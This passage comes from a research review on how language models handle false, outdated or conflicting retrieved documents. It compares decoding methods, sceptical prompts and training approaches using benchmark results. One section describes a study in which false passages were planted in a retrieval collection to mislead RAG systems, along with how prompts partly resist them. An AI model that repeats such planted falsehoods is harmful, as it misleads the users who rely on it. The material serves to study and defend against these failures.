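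### A test with documents that disagree

ACD and ECD compare one passage with the model's memory, so they don't address contradictions between documents. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for such contradictions called DRQA. Its 568 questions concern invented facts about companies, such as how far a grocery chain cut its food waste in the second quarter of 2024. Because the facts are invented, the models answered none of the questions correctly without documents.

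| Type of document | In a set of five | In a set of ten | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | A report gives 8% |
| False | 1 | 2 | A colleague in a chat is "pretty sure" it was 15% |
| Outdated | 1 | 2 | A report from 2023 gives an earlier figure |
| Irrelevant | 2 | 5 | An email about something else |

The only clues are dates and hedged wording. Li and colleagues told the model that wrote the false documents to include subtle signs of uncertainty. They told the model that wrote the outdated documents to present the figures as current, but those figures had to refer to a different period from the correct ones. If the question specifies a period, an outdated document doesn't contradict the correct one, and a model that answers with the outdated figure has misread the document.

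CAD helps little here. It treats the whole retrieved set as one text and subtracts what the model would predict from memory alone. That memory contains neither 8% nor 15%, so the subtraction gives no reason to prefer either figure.

### Contrasting one document with another

Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding (DCCD) contrasts documents with each other instead of with memory:

1. For each document, ask the model, "Does this document contain enough information to answer the question?" The probability of "yes" relative to "no" is the document's first score.
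2. At each token, run the model once with all the documents and once with each document alone.
3. Give each document a second score for how clearly the model favours one next token when it sees only that document. The calculation resembles ECD's.
4. Add the two scores, and find the documents with the highest and lowest totals.
5. Choose the next token using the formula below.

new logit = logit with all documents + gap × (logit with the highest-scoring document − logit with the lowest-scoring one)

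The gap is the difference between the two totals, so the contrast is weak when the documents score alike.

The table shows the share of DRQA answers that a grading model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged correct.

| Model | Ordinary, 5 documents | CAD, 5 | DCCD, 5 | Ordinary, 10 documents | CAD, 10 | DCCD, 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 11.4% | 10.9% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
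| Qwen3.5 9B | 17.8% | 17.8% | 21.5% | 10.6% | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3 14B | 15.0% | 15.5% | 20.3% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 12.3% |

DCCD scored highest in every column pair, beating ordinary decoding by 1.4 to 5.3 points. On four standard question sets, its gains ranged from 0 to 1.7 points. Li and colleagues ran CAD only at *a* = 0.2, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would perform at stronger settings.

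All of these scores are surprisingly low, since three documents in each set of five give a figure and picking one of them at random would be right a third of the time. The grading partly explains this, because it considers only the first sentence and counts a refusal as wrong. When asked how an employee had responded to a simulated phishing attack, Qwen3.5 2B with ordinary decoding began by saying that "there is a discrepancy regarding the specific date of the incident". The grader marked this wrong, although many users would want to know that their sources disagree. CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA also reported a conflict, while DCCD gave the correct account without mentioning one.

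DCCD may therefore gain partly by making the model commit to an answer. It adds in predictions the model makes from a single document, when there is no disagreement between documents to report. When Li and colleagues chose the two contrasted documents at random, Qwen3.5 2B still scored 12.9% with five documents, 1.4 points above ordinary decoding. That is about a quarter of DCCD's gain, but amounts to only eight questions.

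Most of the remaining gain comes from scoring whether each document can answer the question. That score alone worked as well as the full method with five documents and almost as well with ten. The token-level score alone did worse than ordinary decoding with five documents (10.4% against 11.4%) and barely better with ten (7.6% against 7.4%). A model's next-word confidence can be just as high with a false document as with a true one.

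The yes-or-no question has a similar weakness, since it doesn't test whether a document is true or current. The chat message giving 15% contains enough information to answer the food-waste question, unlike the irrelevant email. DCCD will probably often contrast a document that answers the question with one that doesn't. If the chat message scores higher, DCCD could strengthen "15%" as easily as "8%".

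The method is also slow because it needs a separate run for every document at every token. With Qwen3.5 2B on DRQA, DCCD took 20 minutes with five documents, compared with 5 for ordinary decoding, and 38 minutes with ten documents, compared with 8.

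## Does telling the model to doubt the text protect it?

Warning a model that the retrieved text may be wrong makes it repeat false claims from the text less often and only slightly lowers its accuracy when the text is true. The protection is partial, though, and weaker models benefit much less. Prompts that have the model compare its own answer with the document's protect better but also lead it to reject more true documents.

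### Strict, standard and loose instructions

*How faithful are RAG models?* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), the first version of the ClashEval paper, tested GPT-4 on the same questions with three different instructions. The strict instruction was to "absolutely strictly adhere" to the context and not rely on previous knowledge. The standard one was to use the retrieved context to answer the question. The loose one was to consider the context but "use your reasonable judgment based on what you know" about the subject.

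GPT-4 followed the document more often with the strict instruction than with the standard one, regardless of its confidence in its own answer. With the loose instruction, it followed the document much less often as its confidence rose. The paper shows these results as curves, without a number for each instruction, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Doubting the text mainly when the model is confident in its remembered answer makes sense if such answers are usually right. But the curves show how often GPT-4 followed any document, true or altered, so a drop could mean that it avoided more errors or that it rejected more corrections. On the olanzapine question, for instance, trusting its own judgment more would have led GPT-4 to reject a correction.

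### A sceptical prompt and planted passages

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a study of what happens when someone plants false passages in the collection that a RAG system searches. They gave six models questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO (a set of web search queries), along with either a false passage supporting a wrong answer or a true one supporting the right answer.

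The models chose between the right answer, the false one and "I don't know". The neutral prompt told them to answer from the passage. The sceptical prompt added two options, each of which said the passage was incorrect and then gave one of the two answers.

The table shows averages over the three datasets. The first four columns of figures are for false passages, and the last two show correct answers with true passages.

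| Model | Right, neutral | Right, sceptical | False answer, neutral | False answer, sceptical | True passage, neutral | True passage, sceptical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 36.7% | 75.9% | 52.4% | 23.8% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.3% | 80.3% | 40.7% | 18.7% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.0% | 80.0% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 40.0% | 50.7% | 52.3% | 49.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
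| Llama 3 8B | 32.3% | 36.3% | 59.7% | 63.7% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.5% | 32.3% | 56.5% | 67.7% | 98.0% | 97.7% |

The sceptical prompt more than halved the false answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Claude gained almost as many right answers as GPT-4, but only because it said "I don't know" less often than with the neutral prompt, when it did so in 41% of cases. It gave the false answer just as often as before. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model also stopped declining to answer, and both gave more false answers.

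Su and colleagues attribute the difference between models to their knowledge and reasoning ability. Knowledge can't explain all of it, because GPT-3.5 answered more of the questions correctly without a passage (89.3%) than Claude did (84.3%). GPT-3.5 may have been worse at weighing the passage against its own knowledge, or just worse at handling the extra options.

The multiple-choice format makes the protection look stronger than it would be for an open question, because a model that rejects the passage's answer has only one other to choose, and the sceptical prompt explicitly offers the option of calling the passage incorrect. Even so, all six models did better with no passage than with a false passage and the sceptical prompt.

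The prompt also helped in a fuller test, where the models received ten search results from a collection with planted passages. GPT-4's score on Natural Questions, averaged over five search methods, rose from 53 to 73, while GPT-3.5's rose only from 46 to 47. The score balances accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted. Retrieving additional ordinary passages alongside a false one made little difference.

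A third prompt told the models to trust the passage over their own judgment. Compared with the neutral prompt, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points when the passage was true and lowered it by 20.5 points when the passage was false. The sceptical prompt raised accuracy by 1.1 points with true passages and by 18.8 points with false ones.

### "Follow the context" or "prefer the truth"

In *When Context Misleads*, Jin and colleagues tested five open-weight models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on the same questions and passages under each of their two instructions. One instruction was to answer strictly from the text, and the other was to answer truthfully because the text may mislead.

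The questions were open-ended, so a model that rejected a false passage had to supply the right answer itself. The false passages came from NQ-Swap, CounterFact and ConflictBank. For ConflictBank, a language model wrote the misleading evidence based on altered facts from Wikidata.

| Passages | Result | Follow the context | Prefer the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False | Gave the passage's answer | 80.6% | 57.9% |
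| False | Gave the true answer | Not reported | 25.8% |
| True | Gave the right answer | 81.9% | 81.6% |

The 80.6% is the average of fifteen scores, one for each of five models on three datasets. The 57.9% comes from a separate breakdown of answers. That breakdown almost certainly covers the same models and datasets, because its share of true answers (25.8%) matches the average of the fifteen scores under the truth instruction.

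Changing the instruction cut the rate at which the models accepted false text by 22.7 points, but they still gave the false answer more than twice as often as the true one. Not knowing the answers explains only part of this, since the models answered 68.0% of the same questions correctly without a passage. Accuracy fell most on CounterFact, where Qwen3 32B dropped from 84.6% without a passage to 10.0% with a false one, despite the warning.

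Telling the models to doubt the text lowered their scores with true passages by only 0.3 points. This is better evidence that the instruction does little harm than the small change in Su and colleagues' test. Su and colleagues' models already knew 87% of the answers on average, so doubting a true passage would seldom have led to an error. In this test, the models could answer only 43.7% of the true-passage questions from memory, so they needed the text for most of them. Mistral 7B lost the most, at 2.9 points.

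As in *RAG-Stress*, there was no neutral wording, so some of the 22.7 points may come from the strict instruction rather than the warning.

### Asking the model to compare two answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call the goal of these prompts situated faithfulness. A model with this property answers correctly whether the document is true or false, relying on the document or its memory according to how much confidence each deserves. They measure it by averaging the model's accuracy with true documents and with false ones. A model that always copies the document scores 50%, as does one that always answers from memory and is right half the time.

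They tried several ways of reaching this goal, including these three:

- **Warning only** (ImplicitSCR, for self-guided confidence reasoning). The prompt says that the document may not be trustworthy and tells the model to use its judgment. The question comes before the document, and the model gives only an answer.
- **Written comparison** (ExplicitSCR). The model first answers once from memory and once from the document. It then explains how it reached its own answer, checks the document against the facts it used, and chooses.
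- **Confidence rule** (InternalConf). The model again produces two answers, but software makes the choice. It takes the answer from memory if the model gave it a high enough probability and the document's answer otherwise.

The tests used six question sets, with one true and one false document for each question. One set, RedditQA, takes its false documents from mistakes people made in real Reddit posts. The table shows average accuracy over the six sets.

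| Method | GPT-4o mini, false text | GPT-4o mini, true text | Llama 3 8B, false text | Llama 3 8B, true text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 10.1% | 93.3% | 10.2% | 91.8% |
| Warning only | 46.2% | 91.6% | 25.0% | 86.4% |
| Written comparison | 51.9% | 87.1% | 27.5% | 79.5% |
| Confidence rule | 52.5% | 81.4% | 43.3% | 74.1% |

Without a document, GPT-4o mini answered 59.0% of the questions correctly and Llama answered 47.4%. These scores are roughly the most each model could achieve when given false text. With the written comparison, GPT-4o mini came fairly close to its limit. For the larger GPT-4o, Huang and colleagues report that self-guided reasoning raised the combined score by 24.2 points over the ordinary prompt.

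Llama did better with the confidence rule than with its own written reasoning. One question asked where Richard Daley had been mayor for 21 years, and the false document said Philadelphia. Llama correctly wrote that Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976. But it then wrote that it had no information about him being mayor of another city, took the document's detail as a sign of knowledge, and answered "Philadelphia". Training Llama on good and bad examples of such reasoning raised its combined score from 53.5% to 62.4%.

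The order of the question and document in the prompt also affected scores. In a preliminary test on three of the question sets, GPT-4o mini averaged 58.4% with false text when the question came first and 37.5% when the document came first. With the ordinary prompt, which also puts the document first, it averaged 11.9% on the same sets. If the preliminary test used the warning prompt, which seems likely from the scores, then nearly half of the gain came from moving the question. Huang and colleagues tested the order only with false documents, so we don't know whether putting the question first lowers scores with true ones.

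### Was the 2026 retest fair?

Jin and colleagues reran the written comparison and three rules on their five models. One was the confidence rule. In the other two, the model judged whether its own answer was correct or whether the document was, and the software chose accordingly.

| Method | False text | True text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth instruction alone | 25.8% | 81.6% |
| Written comparison | 11.8% | 15.2% |
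| Confidence rule | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| Model judges its own answer | 52.1% | 62.7% |
| Model judges the document | 41.6% | 66.7% |

The results for the written comparison are hard to believe. Using it on TriviaQA with true text, Llama 3 8B scored 8.8% in the retest and 86.7% in the original study. The retest added distracting documents, but that can't explain such a large gap. In the retest, Llama answered 69.8% of these questions correctly without text and 88.0% when told to follow the text. Both answers must therefore have been right for at least 57.8% of the questions, and choosing either one would have been correct on those.

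The 15.2% result is more likely due to a fault in formatting or scoring than to bad judgment by the model. The method produces a long explanation with the answer on the last line, while the retest was built around short answers. If the software cut off the explanation or tried to match all of it, it would mark a correct choice as wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether written comparison works.

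The retest also left out the kind of model that had done best in the original study. There, written reasoning worked well for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but did little for Llama 3 8B, whose combined score rose by only 2.5 points. All five models in the retest were open-weight, with at most 32 billion parameters.

The results for the rules look more reliable. With the confidence rule and true text, Llama scored 75.2% on TriviaQA, not far below the original 83.0%. The rules also led, as before, to many more right answers when the text was false and many fewer when it was true. Their gains look smaller partly because the baseline prompt in the retest already contained a warning, while Huang and colleagues used an ordinary prompt as their baseline.

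The retest had no method called "warning only", but its truth instruction is similar. When given false text, Llama scored 35.6% with the truth instruction in the retest and 25.0% with the warning-only method in the original study. The two studies used different questions, but in both, Llama was wrong most of the time despite the warning.

### What does the protection cost when the text is true?

As with the decoders, each method has a break-even share of false documents. Here it is

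points lost with true text ÷ (points gained with false text + points lost with true text)

The table applies this to each approach, with changes rounded to whole points. Each row compares an approach with an ordinary or neutral prompt, except the three rows from Jin and colleagues. The first of these compares the truth instruction with the strict one, and the other two each compare a method with the truth instruction alone.

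| Approach | Study | Change, false text | Change, true text | Break-even share of false documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical prompt, six models | Su and colleagues | +19 | +1 | None needed |
| Truth instruction, five models | Jin and colleagues | At least +6 | Less than 1 lost | At most 5% |
| Warning only, GPT-4o mini | Huang and colleagues | +36 | −2 | 4% |
| Written comparison, GPT-4o mini | Huang and colleagues | +42 | −6 | 13% |
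| Confidence rule, GPT-4o mini | Huang and colleagues | +42 | −12 | 22% |
| Warning only, Llama 3 8B | Huang and colleagues | +15 | −5 | 27% |
| Written comparison, Llama 3 8B | Huang and colleagues | +17 | −12 | 42% |
| Confidence rule, Llama 3 8B | Huang and colleagues | +33 | −18 | 35% |
| Confidence rule, five models | Jin and colleagues | +31 | −26 | 45% |
| Written comparison, five models | Jin and colleagues | −14 | −66 | Never |

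The truth instruction raised the share of true answers by at least 6 percentage points over the strict instruction. Under the strict instruction, 80.6% of answers repeated the false text, so at most 19.4% could have been true, compared with 25.8% under the truth instruction.

For GPT-4o mini, a plain warning helps more than it hurts if about one document in twenty is false. The written comparison gains 6 more points than the warning when the text is false but loses 5 more when it is true, so it beats the warning only if more than about 44% of documents are false. The comparison came out slightly ahead in Huang and colleagues' combined score because half of their documents were false. Few search systems would return that many false pages unless someone had tampered with the collection.

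These averages don't show how the losses vary across datasets. On FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, the written comparison lowered accuracy with true text from 96.3% to 82.7% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 66.0% for Llama. A model's memory is most likely to be out of date on such questions, so the model can mistake a correct page for an incorrect one.

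## Can a method decide case by case whether to follow the text?

Two recent decoding methods, Adaptive Regime Routing and Intent-Guided Decoding, can do this to some extent. They recover many of the true answers that a false document would otherwise displace, and most models lose only a few points when the document is true. But both methods judge a document mainly by how it changes the model's predictions, which is only indirect evidence of its truth. FaithfulRAG, a prompting method that also compares the model's memory with the text, mostly improves how well models read the text.

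### FaithfulRAG: finding the right part of the passage

Zhang and colleagues designed FaithfulRAG to compare memory with the text instead of suppressing it, which they blamed for the misreadings in their error study. It works in five steps:

1. Ask the model what knowledge the question requires.
2. Ask it to write a background document of about 100 words from that knowledge, without the passage.
3. Ask it to extract short factual statements from its own document.
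4. Cut the retrieved passage into small chunks and find the five closest in meaning to those statements.
5. Give the model these chunks, labelled as facts, along with the whole passage. Ask it to reason from the chunks and turn to the rest of the passage only if they aren't enough.

FaithfulRAG uses statements from the model's memory only as search terms, to decide which part of the passage to read. The "facts" in the final prompt are pieces of the passage, so the prompt contains nothing from the model's memory. The method has no step for rejecting the passage.

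One of the paper's examples is a FaithEval question about what will probably happen to a planet that spins faster after a meteorite impact. Such a planet has shorter days, but the invented passage says that its gravity becomes stronger. Llama 3.1 8B wrote correct statements about momentum from memory, and the search used them to pick out chunks about rotation and gravity. The model then reported "no conflicting information" and answered that gravity would become stronger, which the test counts as correct.

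On KRE's altered passages, FaithfulRAG raised the same model's accuracy from 67.8% to 79.9% on MuSiQue and from 69.5% to 86.3% on SQuAD. These are large gains, but both tests count the passage's false answer as correct. The effect of this scoring is clearest on FaithEval, where Llama without a passage scored only 7.6% on school-level science questions because true answers count as errors.

The higher scores therefore mean that Llama accepted more false text. The paper's accuracy figures and memorization ratios together imply that the share of true answers fell from about 14% to 11% on MuSiQue and from 18% to 13% on SQuAD.

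FaithfulRAG seems to improve reading. Misreadings fell from 7.1% to 3.1% of answers on SQuAD, but rose slightly on MuSiQue, from 5.2% to 6.0%. On unaltered passages, where the faithful answer is also the true one, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.3% on MuSiQue and from 95.2% to 96.6% on SQuAD. Those gains are small, but every prompt and decoder in the comparison did worse on at least one of the two datasets.

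Most of the benefit comes from the structured reasoning in the last step. When Zhang and colleagues just placed the matching chunks in front of the passage, the average score over four datasets fell from 81.9% to 59.8%, below the ordinary prompt's 67.0%. Skipping either of the first two steps lowered the score by less than two points.

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning, without the matching chunks, lowered the MuSiQue score to 52.7%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model relied less on passages that contradicted it. They treat this as a failure, but these passages were false, so relying on them less was correct. Their figures don't show how many of the lost answers were replaced by true ones.

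### Adaptive Regime Routing: trusting the more confident prediction

Jiang and colleagues built Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR) on their formula for combining the predictions with and without the text, in which *t* = 1 is ordinary decoding with the text, lower values move towards memory and higher ones amplify the text. ARR chooses a side of 1 at every token:

- If the model's top token has a higher probability with the text than without it, *t* = 1 + *s*.
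- Otherwise, *t* = 1 − *s*.

The strength *s* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as in AdaCAD, but AdaCAD always pushes towards the text.

The table shows exact-match percentages for four base models. The last two columns are averages over Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TabMWP, where the model is given passages or tables that contain the information needed to answer.

| Model | Resistance, greedy | Resistance, ARR | Correction, greedy | Correction, ARR | Ordinary questions, greedy | Ordinary questions, ARR |
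| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.50 | 33.25 | 59.50 | 75.00 | 33.5 | 35.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.25 | 22.50 | 91.25 | 88.00 | 30.8 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.00 | 15.75 | 89.50 | 85.75 | 41.5 | 40.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.75 | 17.00 | 86.50 | 84.25 | 37.6 | 36.7 |

ARR raised resistance to between 15.75% and 33.25%, while no earlier contrastive decoder reached 3.5% on any of these models. Without a document, the four models answered 72% to 94% of the same questions correctly, so even with ARR, a false page displaced most of their correct answers.

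According to the paper's abstract, ARR achieves this without sacrificing correction. That holds for Llama 3, but the other three models lost between 2.25 and 3.75 points on correction cases. Llama 3's gain on these cases probably comes more from shorter answers than from choosing the right source, since moving slightly towards memory also stopped some of its answers from running on.

Deciding token by token works better than a fixed blend. With *t* fixed at 0.75, all four models scored lower than with ARR on both resistance and correction. Mistral, for example, scored 15.75% on resistance and 66.0% on correction, compared with 22.5% and 88.0% with ARR.

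On ordinary questions, some individual scores changed more than the averages did. Qwen2.5 gained 5.8 points on TriviaQA and lost 12.0 on Natural Questions, where three of the four models did worse with ARR than with greedy decoding.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain in resistance to the choice of direction, because ARR still beat the earlier decoders with its strength *s* fixed at 0.5. But adjusting the strength also matters for the gain over greedy decoding. Averaged over the three kinds of TriState-Bench case, ARR improved Qwen2.5's score over greedy decoding by only 1.1 points with fixed strength, compared with 4.4 for the full method.

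Instruction-tuned models, which most RAG systems use, lost more accuracy on correction cases than base models did. ARR raised resistance from 0.75% to 24.5% for Llama 3 and from 2.5% to 26.5% for Mistral, but lowered correction by 5.75 and 4.5 points. For Llama 2, resistance rose by only 10.5 points and correction fell by 17.8, so ARR would help only if more than about 63% of conflicts involved a false document. For the three base models that lost on correction, that threshold is between 13% and 20%.

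### What if a false page makes the model confident?

ARR's rule works if a model's confidence is lower with a false page than when it answers from memory, and higher with a true page. The made-up probabilities below show what happens when this condition fails. The user asks for either the capital of France or the number of World Cups Argentina has won.

| Page | From memory | With the page | ARR moves towards | Greedy answer | ARR answer |
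| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, fairly persuasive | Paris 0.90, Lyon 0.05 | Paris 0.40, Lyon 0.55 | Memory | Lyon | Paris |
| False, very persuasive | Paris 0.90, Lyon 0.05 | Paris 0.03, Lyon 0.95 | Text | Lyon | Lyon |
| True, fairly persuasive | Two 0.90, three 0.05 | Two 0.40, three 0.55 | Memory | Three | Two |
| True, very persuasive | Two 0.90, three 0.05 | Two 0.03, three 0.95 | Text | Three | Three |

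ARR recovers the correct answer, "Paris", when the false page is only fairly persuasive, but with the same numbers it also rejects the correct answer "three" in favour of the model's outdated memory. When the false page is very persuasive, ARR strengthens "Lyon", as CAD would. Whether ARR favours the page or the model's memory depends on how convincing the page is to the model, and a well-written false page can be more convincing than a clumsy true one.

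There is evidence that this happens in practice. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) looked at questions that models answered correctly alone but wrongly after reading misleading text. Qwen2.5 7B was more confident in the wrong answers than it had been in the right ones. The base version of this model also had the lowest resistance score with ARR, which fits the explanation, but a single model is weak evidence.

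*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tested whether three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) would decline to answer when the evidence was bad. Told to abstain if the text was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the passages lacked the answer, but 41.6% when one passage contained a fluent false answer. Of those answers, 3% were right and 63% repeated the false name.

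The study then added a check against the model's memory, in which the software abstained if the model gave a different answer without the passages and rated its confidence in that answer at 50 or more out of 100. This cut the answer rate on misleading questions to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. A less strict check, in which a separate model looked for passages that contradicted the remembered answer, kept more of the correct answers. It failed when the false passage and the model's memory contained the same mistake, because there was no conflict to find.

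Another confidence-based decoder, CK-PLUG, also did poorly in a direct test. It uses entropy to set the balance between the retrieved text and the model's memory. Pham and Tran ran it on Llama 3.1 8B with their Wikidata questions, for which the supplied facts were right, missing, false or contradictory. CK-PLUG scored 11.4 (right answers minus wrong ones), compared with 27.5 for an ordinary prompt.

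ARR also doesn't account for what the user wants. The TriState-Bench prompt told the models to answer using only the references, so each extra resistance point came from overriding that instruction. Someone asking about a contract wouldn't want the model to override it.

### Intent-Guided Decoding: starting from the user's instruction

Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD), from Jin and colleagues, works differently depending on whether the prompt asks for an answer strictly from the text or for the truth. It compares three kinds of prediction:

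- The ordinary prediction uses the user's full prompt, including the retrieved text.
- The text prediction uses a strict instruction and the snippet that best matches the question.
- The memory prediction uses no text and averages over three differently worded prompts.

IGD first checks whether to take the whole answer from memory. It does if the three memory prompts give sufficiently consistent answers, the memory prediction gives the memory answer at least three times the probability of the text's answer, and the ordinary prediction doesn't give the text's answer the higher probability. For answers of several tokens, it uses the average per token.

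Otherwise, IGD writes the answer one token at a time and scores each candidate as

ordinary prediction × (text prediction ÷ memory prediction)^λ

A positive λ pushes towards the text, as in CAD, and a negative one pushes towards memory. IGD leaves the ordinary prediction alone when the text and memory predictions are similar. When they differ, it sets the direction using

odds of trusting the text = starting odds × (confidence with the text ÷ confidence from memory)

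The starting odds are 9 to 1 for the strict instruction and 3 to 7 for the truth instruction. Confidence runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the prediction concentrates on one token. Finally, IGD weakens the push if the snippet doesn't support the text's answer well or if the memory prompts disagree.

The instruction strongly influences whether IGD moves towards the text or towards memory. With the truth instruction, IGD moves towards the text only if the text prediction is more than 2.3 times as confident as the memory prediction. This is impossible when the memory prediction's confidence is above 0.43, however clear the text is. This limit protects against the confident false page that defeats ARR, but it also makes IGD move towards memory when the page is clear and correct. IGD can then follow the correct page only if the ordinary prediction already favours it strongly enough to outweigh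 that move.

### Gains under false text and losses under true text

The baseline in this table is the truth instruction without IGD. Each figure averages three datasets, and the "no text" column shows how many of the false-text questions the model could answer from memory.

| Model | No text | False text, instruction alone | False text, IGD | True text, instruction alone | True text, IGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
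| Qwen3 32B | 70.3% | 17.3% | 65.7% | 84.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.8% | 30.0% | 73.9% | 86.2% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 83.7% | 79.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.3% | 13.4% | 42.6% | 71.9% | 69.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 61.1% | 32.5% | 56.9% | 81.3% | 77.3% |

On average, IGD gained 33.8 points with false text and lost 3.6 with true text, so it helps overall if more than about 10% of documents are false. The confidence rule in the same study did about as well as IGD with false text (57.2% against 59.6%) but much worse with true text (55.9% against 78.0%). The prompt already contained the warning, which makes IGD's gain more impressive than a gain over an ordinary prompt.

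The share of answers that repeated the false text fell from 57.9% to 22.5%. Most of the answers that no longer repeated it became true, but the share of refusals and unrelated answers also rose slightly, from 16.3% to 19.2%.

The loss with true text may be larger on the questions the models couldn't answer from memory, where it matters most. These made up 56% of the questions. If all the lost answers came from this group, its accuracy fell by more than 6 points.

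With the strict instruction, IGD instead made the models give the false passage's answer more often (84.9% of the time, up from 80.6%), which is what someone asking about the document would want. Accuracy with true passages fell by one point.

On Qwen2.5 14B, Jin and colleagues also varied the maximum strength of the correction and the initial trust in the text. Raising the strength or lowering the initial trust generally led the model to answer more questions correctly when the text was false but fewer when it was true. Jin and colleagues call this trade-off a core limitation of the method.

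In ablations, they removed or changed one part of IGD at a time and found that some parts ease the trade-off. All figures are for Qwen2.5 14B with the truth instruction.

| Version | False text | True text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction alone | 30.0% | 86.2% |
| One memory prompt instead of three | 54.5% | 85.5% |
| No token-level correction | 52.8% | 82.7% |
| No preference from the instruction | 63.1% | 82.7% |
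| No whole-answer check | 63.0% | 81.3% |
| Full method | 73.7% | 81.4% |
| Correction even without a conflict | 70.5% | 77.5% |
| No reliability scaling | 68.6% | 76.1% |

Using three memory prompts instead of one raised the score with false text by 19.2 points but lowered the score with true text by 4.1, so it moved the model along the same trade-off. The whole-answer check added 10.7 points with false text without lowering the score with true text. Limiting the correction to real conflicts and scaling it by reliability each improved both scores.

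When Jin and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of their simple word-matching search to choose the snippet, the share of snippets that supported the answer rose from 83% to 99% for true text and from 79% to 87% for false text. But the final answers became slightly less accurate for both. They suggest that word matching picks shorter snippets, which suit IGD's other calculations better.

IGD also needs an instruction to follow the text or to seek the truth, which many real questions lack.

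### Training a model to be selective

All these methods leave the model unchanged. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to decide when to follow the text. Its method, SCOPE, is motivated by the observation that training a model only to resist misleading text can teach it to ignore all retrieved text.

They measure this with MIST, a set of 1,000 questions, mostly reasoning problems in maths, science and common sense. Each question appears in four versions: with no added text, with a hint towards a wrong answer, with a hint towards the right answer, and with irrelevant text. The hints include retrieved documents, answer keys and forum replies.

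For its training data, SCOPE selects other questions that the model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong after a misleading hint. It pairs a correct response, usually the model's own, with the wrong response that followed the hint. It then trains the model to prefer the correct response in all four versions of the question, weighting each version equally. The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

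The last column shows how often the misleading hint made the model lose an answer that it had got right without any added text.

| Model and method | No added text | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | Right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 35.0% |
| With a warning | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 18.3% |
| DPO on misleading hints only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 92.5% | 19.1% |
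| SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 31.5% |
| With a warning | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| DPO on misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 23.3% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 20.6% |

After Llama was trained on misleading hints alone, a correct hint lowered its accuracy from 70.9% to 56.4%, apparently because the model had learned to avoid whatever answer a hint suggested. SCOPE avoided this problem and improved or preserved accuracy in every version. But with misleading hints, a plain warning came within about a point of SCOPE's accuracy for both models, and SCOPE's advantage was mostly in the other three versions.

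It is less clear whether SCOPE teaches a model when to trust text. The preferred response is the same in all four versions, and the model could usually produce it without the hint. A model could therefore do well in training by solving every problem itself. With SCOPE, the benefit of a correct hint shrank slightly, from 3.6 to 3.1 points for Qwen and from 9.0 to 8.0 for Llama. The models could still use correct text, but SCOPE didn't make them better at it.

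Retrieved documents were among the most misleading kinds of hint. They made Qwen lose 52.0% of its right answers before SCOPE and 24.7% afterwards. GPT-5.5, which Sun and colleagues tested without extra training, lost 25.5% to retrieved documents and 10.5% overall. These rates may understate the problem for factual questions, because a model can often check a maths answer by working it out again, but it can't do that for a company's history or the date of a treaty.

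### Tests that favour memory

Most of these gains come from questions where the model's memory was right. TriState-Bench's resistance cases include only facts the model reliably knows, and MIST's main score counts only questions the model answered correctly without the hint. IGD's false-text questions weren't selected this way for each model, but the models could answer 68% of them from memory. Testing on questions the model can answer from memory is a sensible way to measure resistance, but it favours any method that moves answers back towards memory.

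Real collections can look very different. If every case in the *Divide-Then-Align* figures for Natural Questions where only one source held the answer counts as a conflict, the text would be at fault in about 5% of conflicts. That is below ARR's break-even share for each of the three base models that lost on correction, and those models also did worse with ARR on Natural Questions.

Outdated memory is a particular problem because the model can be sure of an outdated answer and repeat it each time it is asked. In the original Argentina example, if all three of IGD's memory prompts produce "two", the outdated answer passes every test for taking the whole answer from memory. It is consistent, memory favours it by 3.5 to 1, and it is still slightly ahead in the ordinary prediction.

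None of the methods checks a document's author or date, or whether other sources agree with it. Jiang and colleagues list ARR's lack of a source reliability model among its limitations. IGD's reliability score checks whether the snippet supports the text's answer, but a false snippet can support a false answer.

### What the methods need to run

| Method | Extra work for each question | Needs token probabilities | Needs training |
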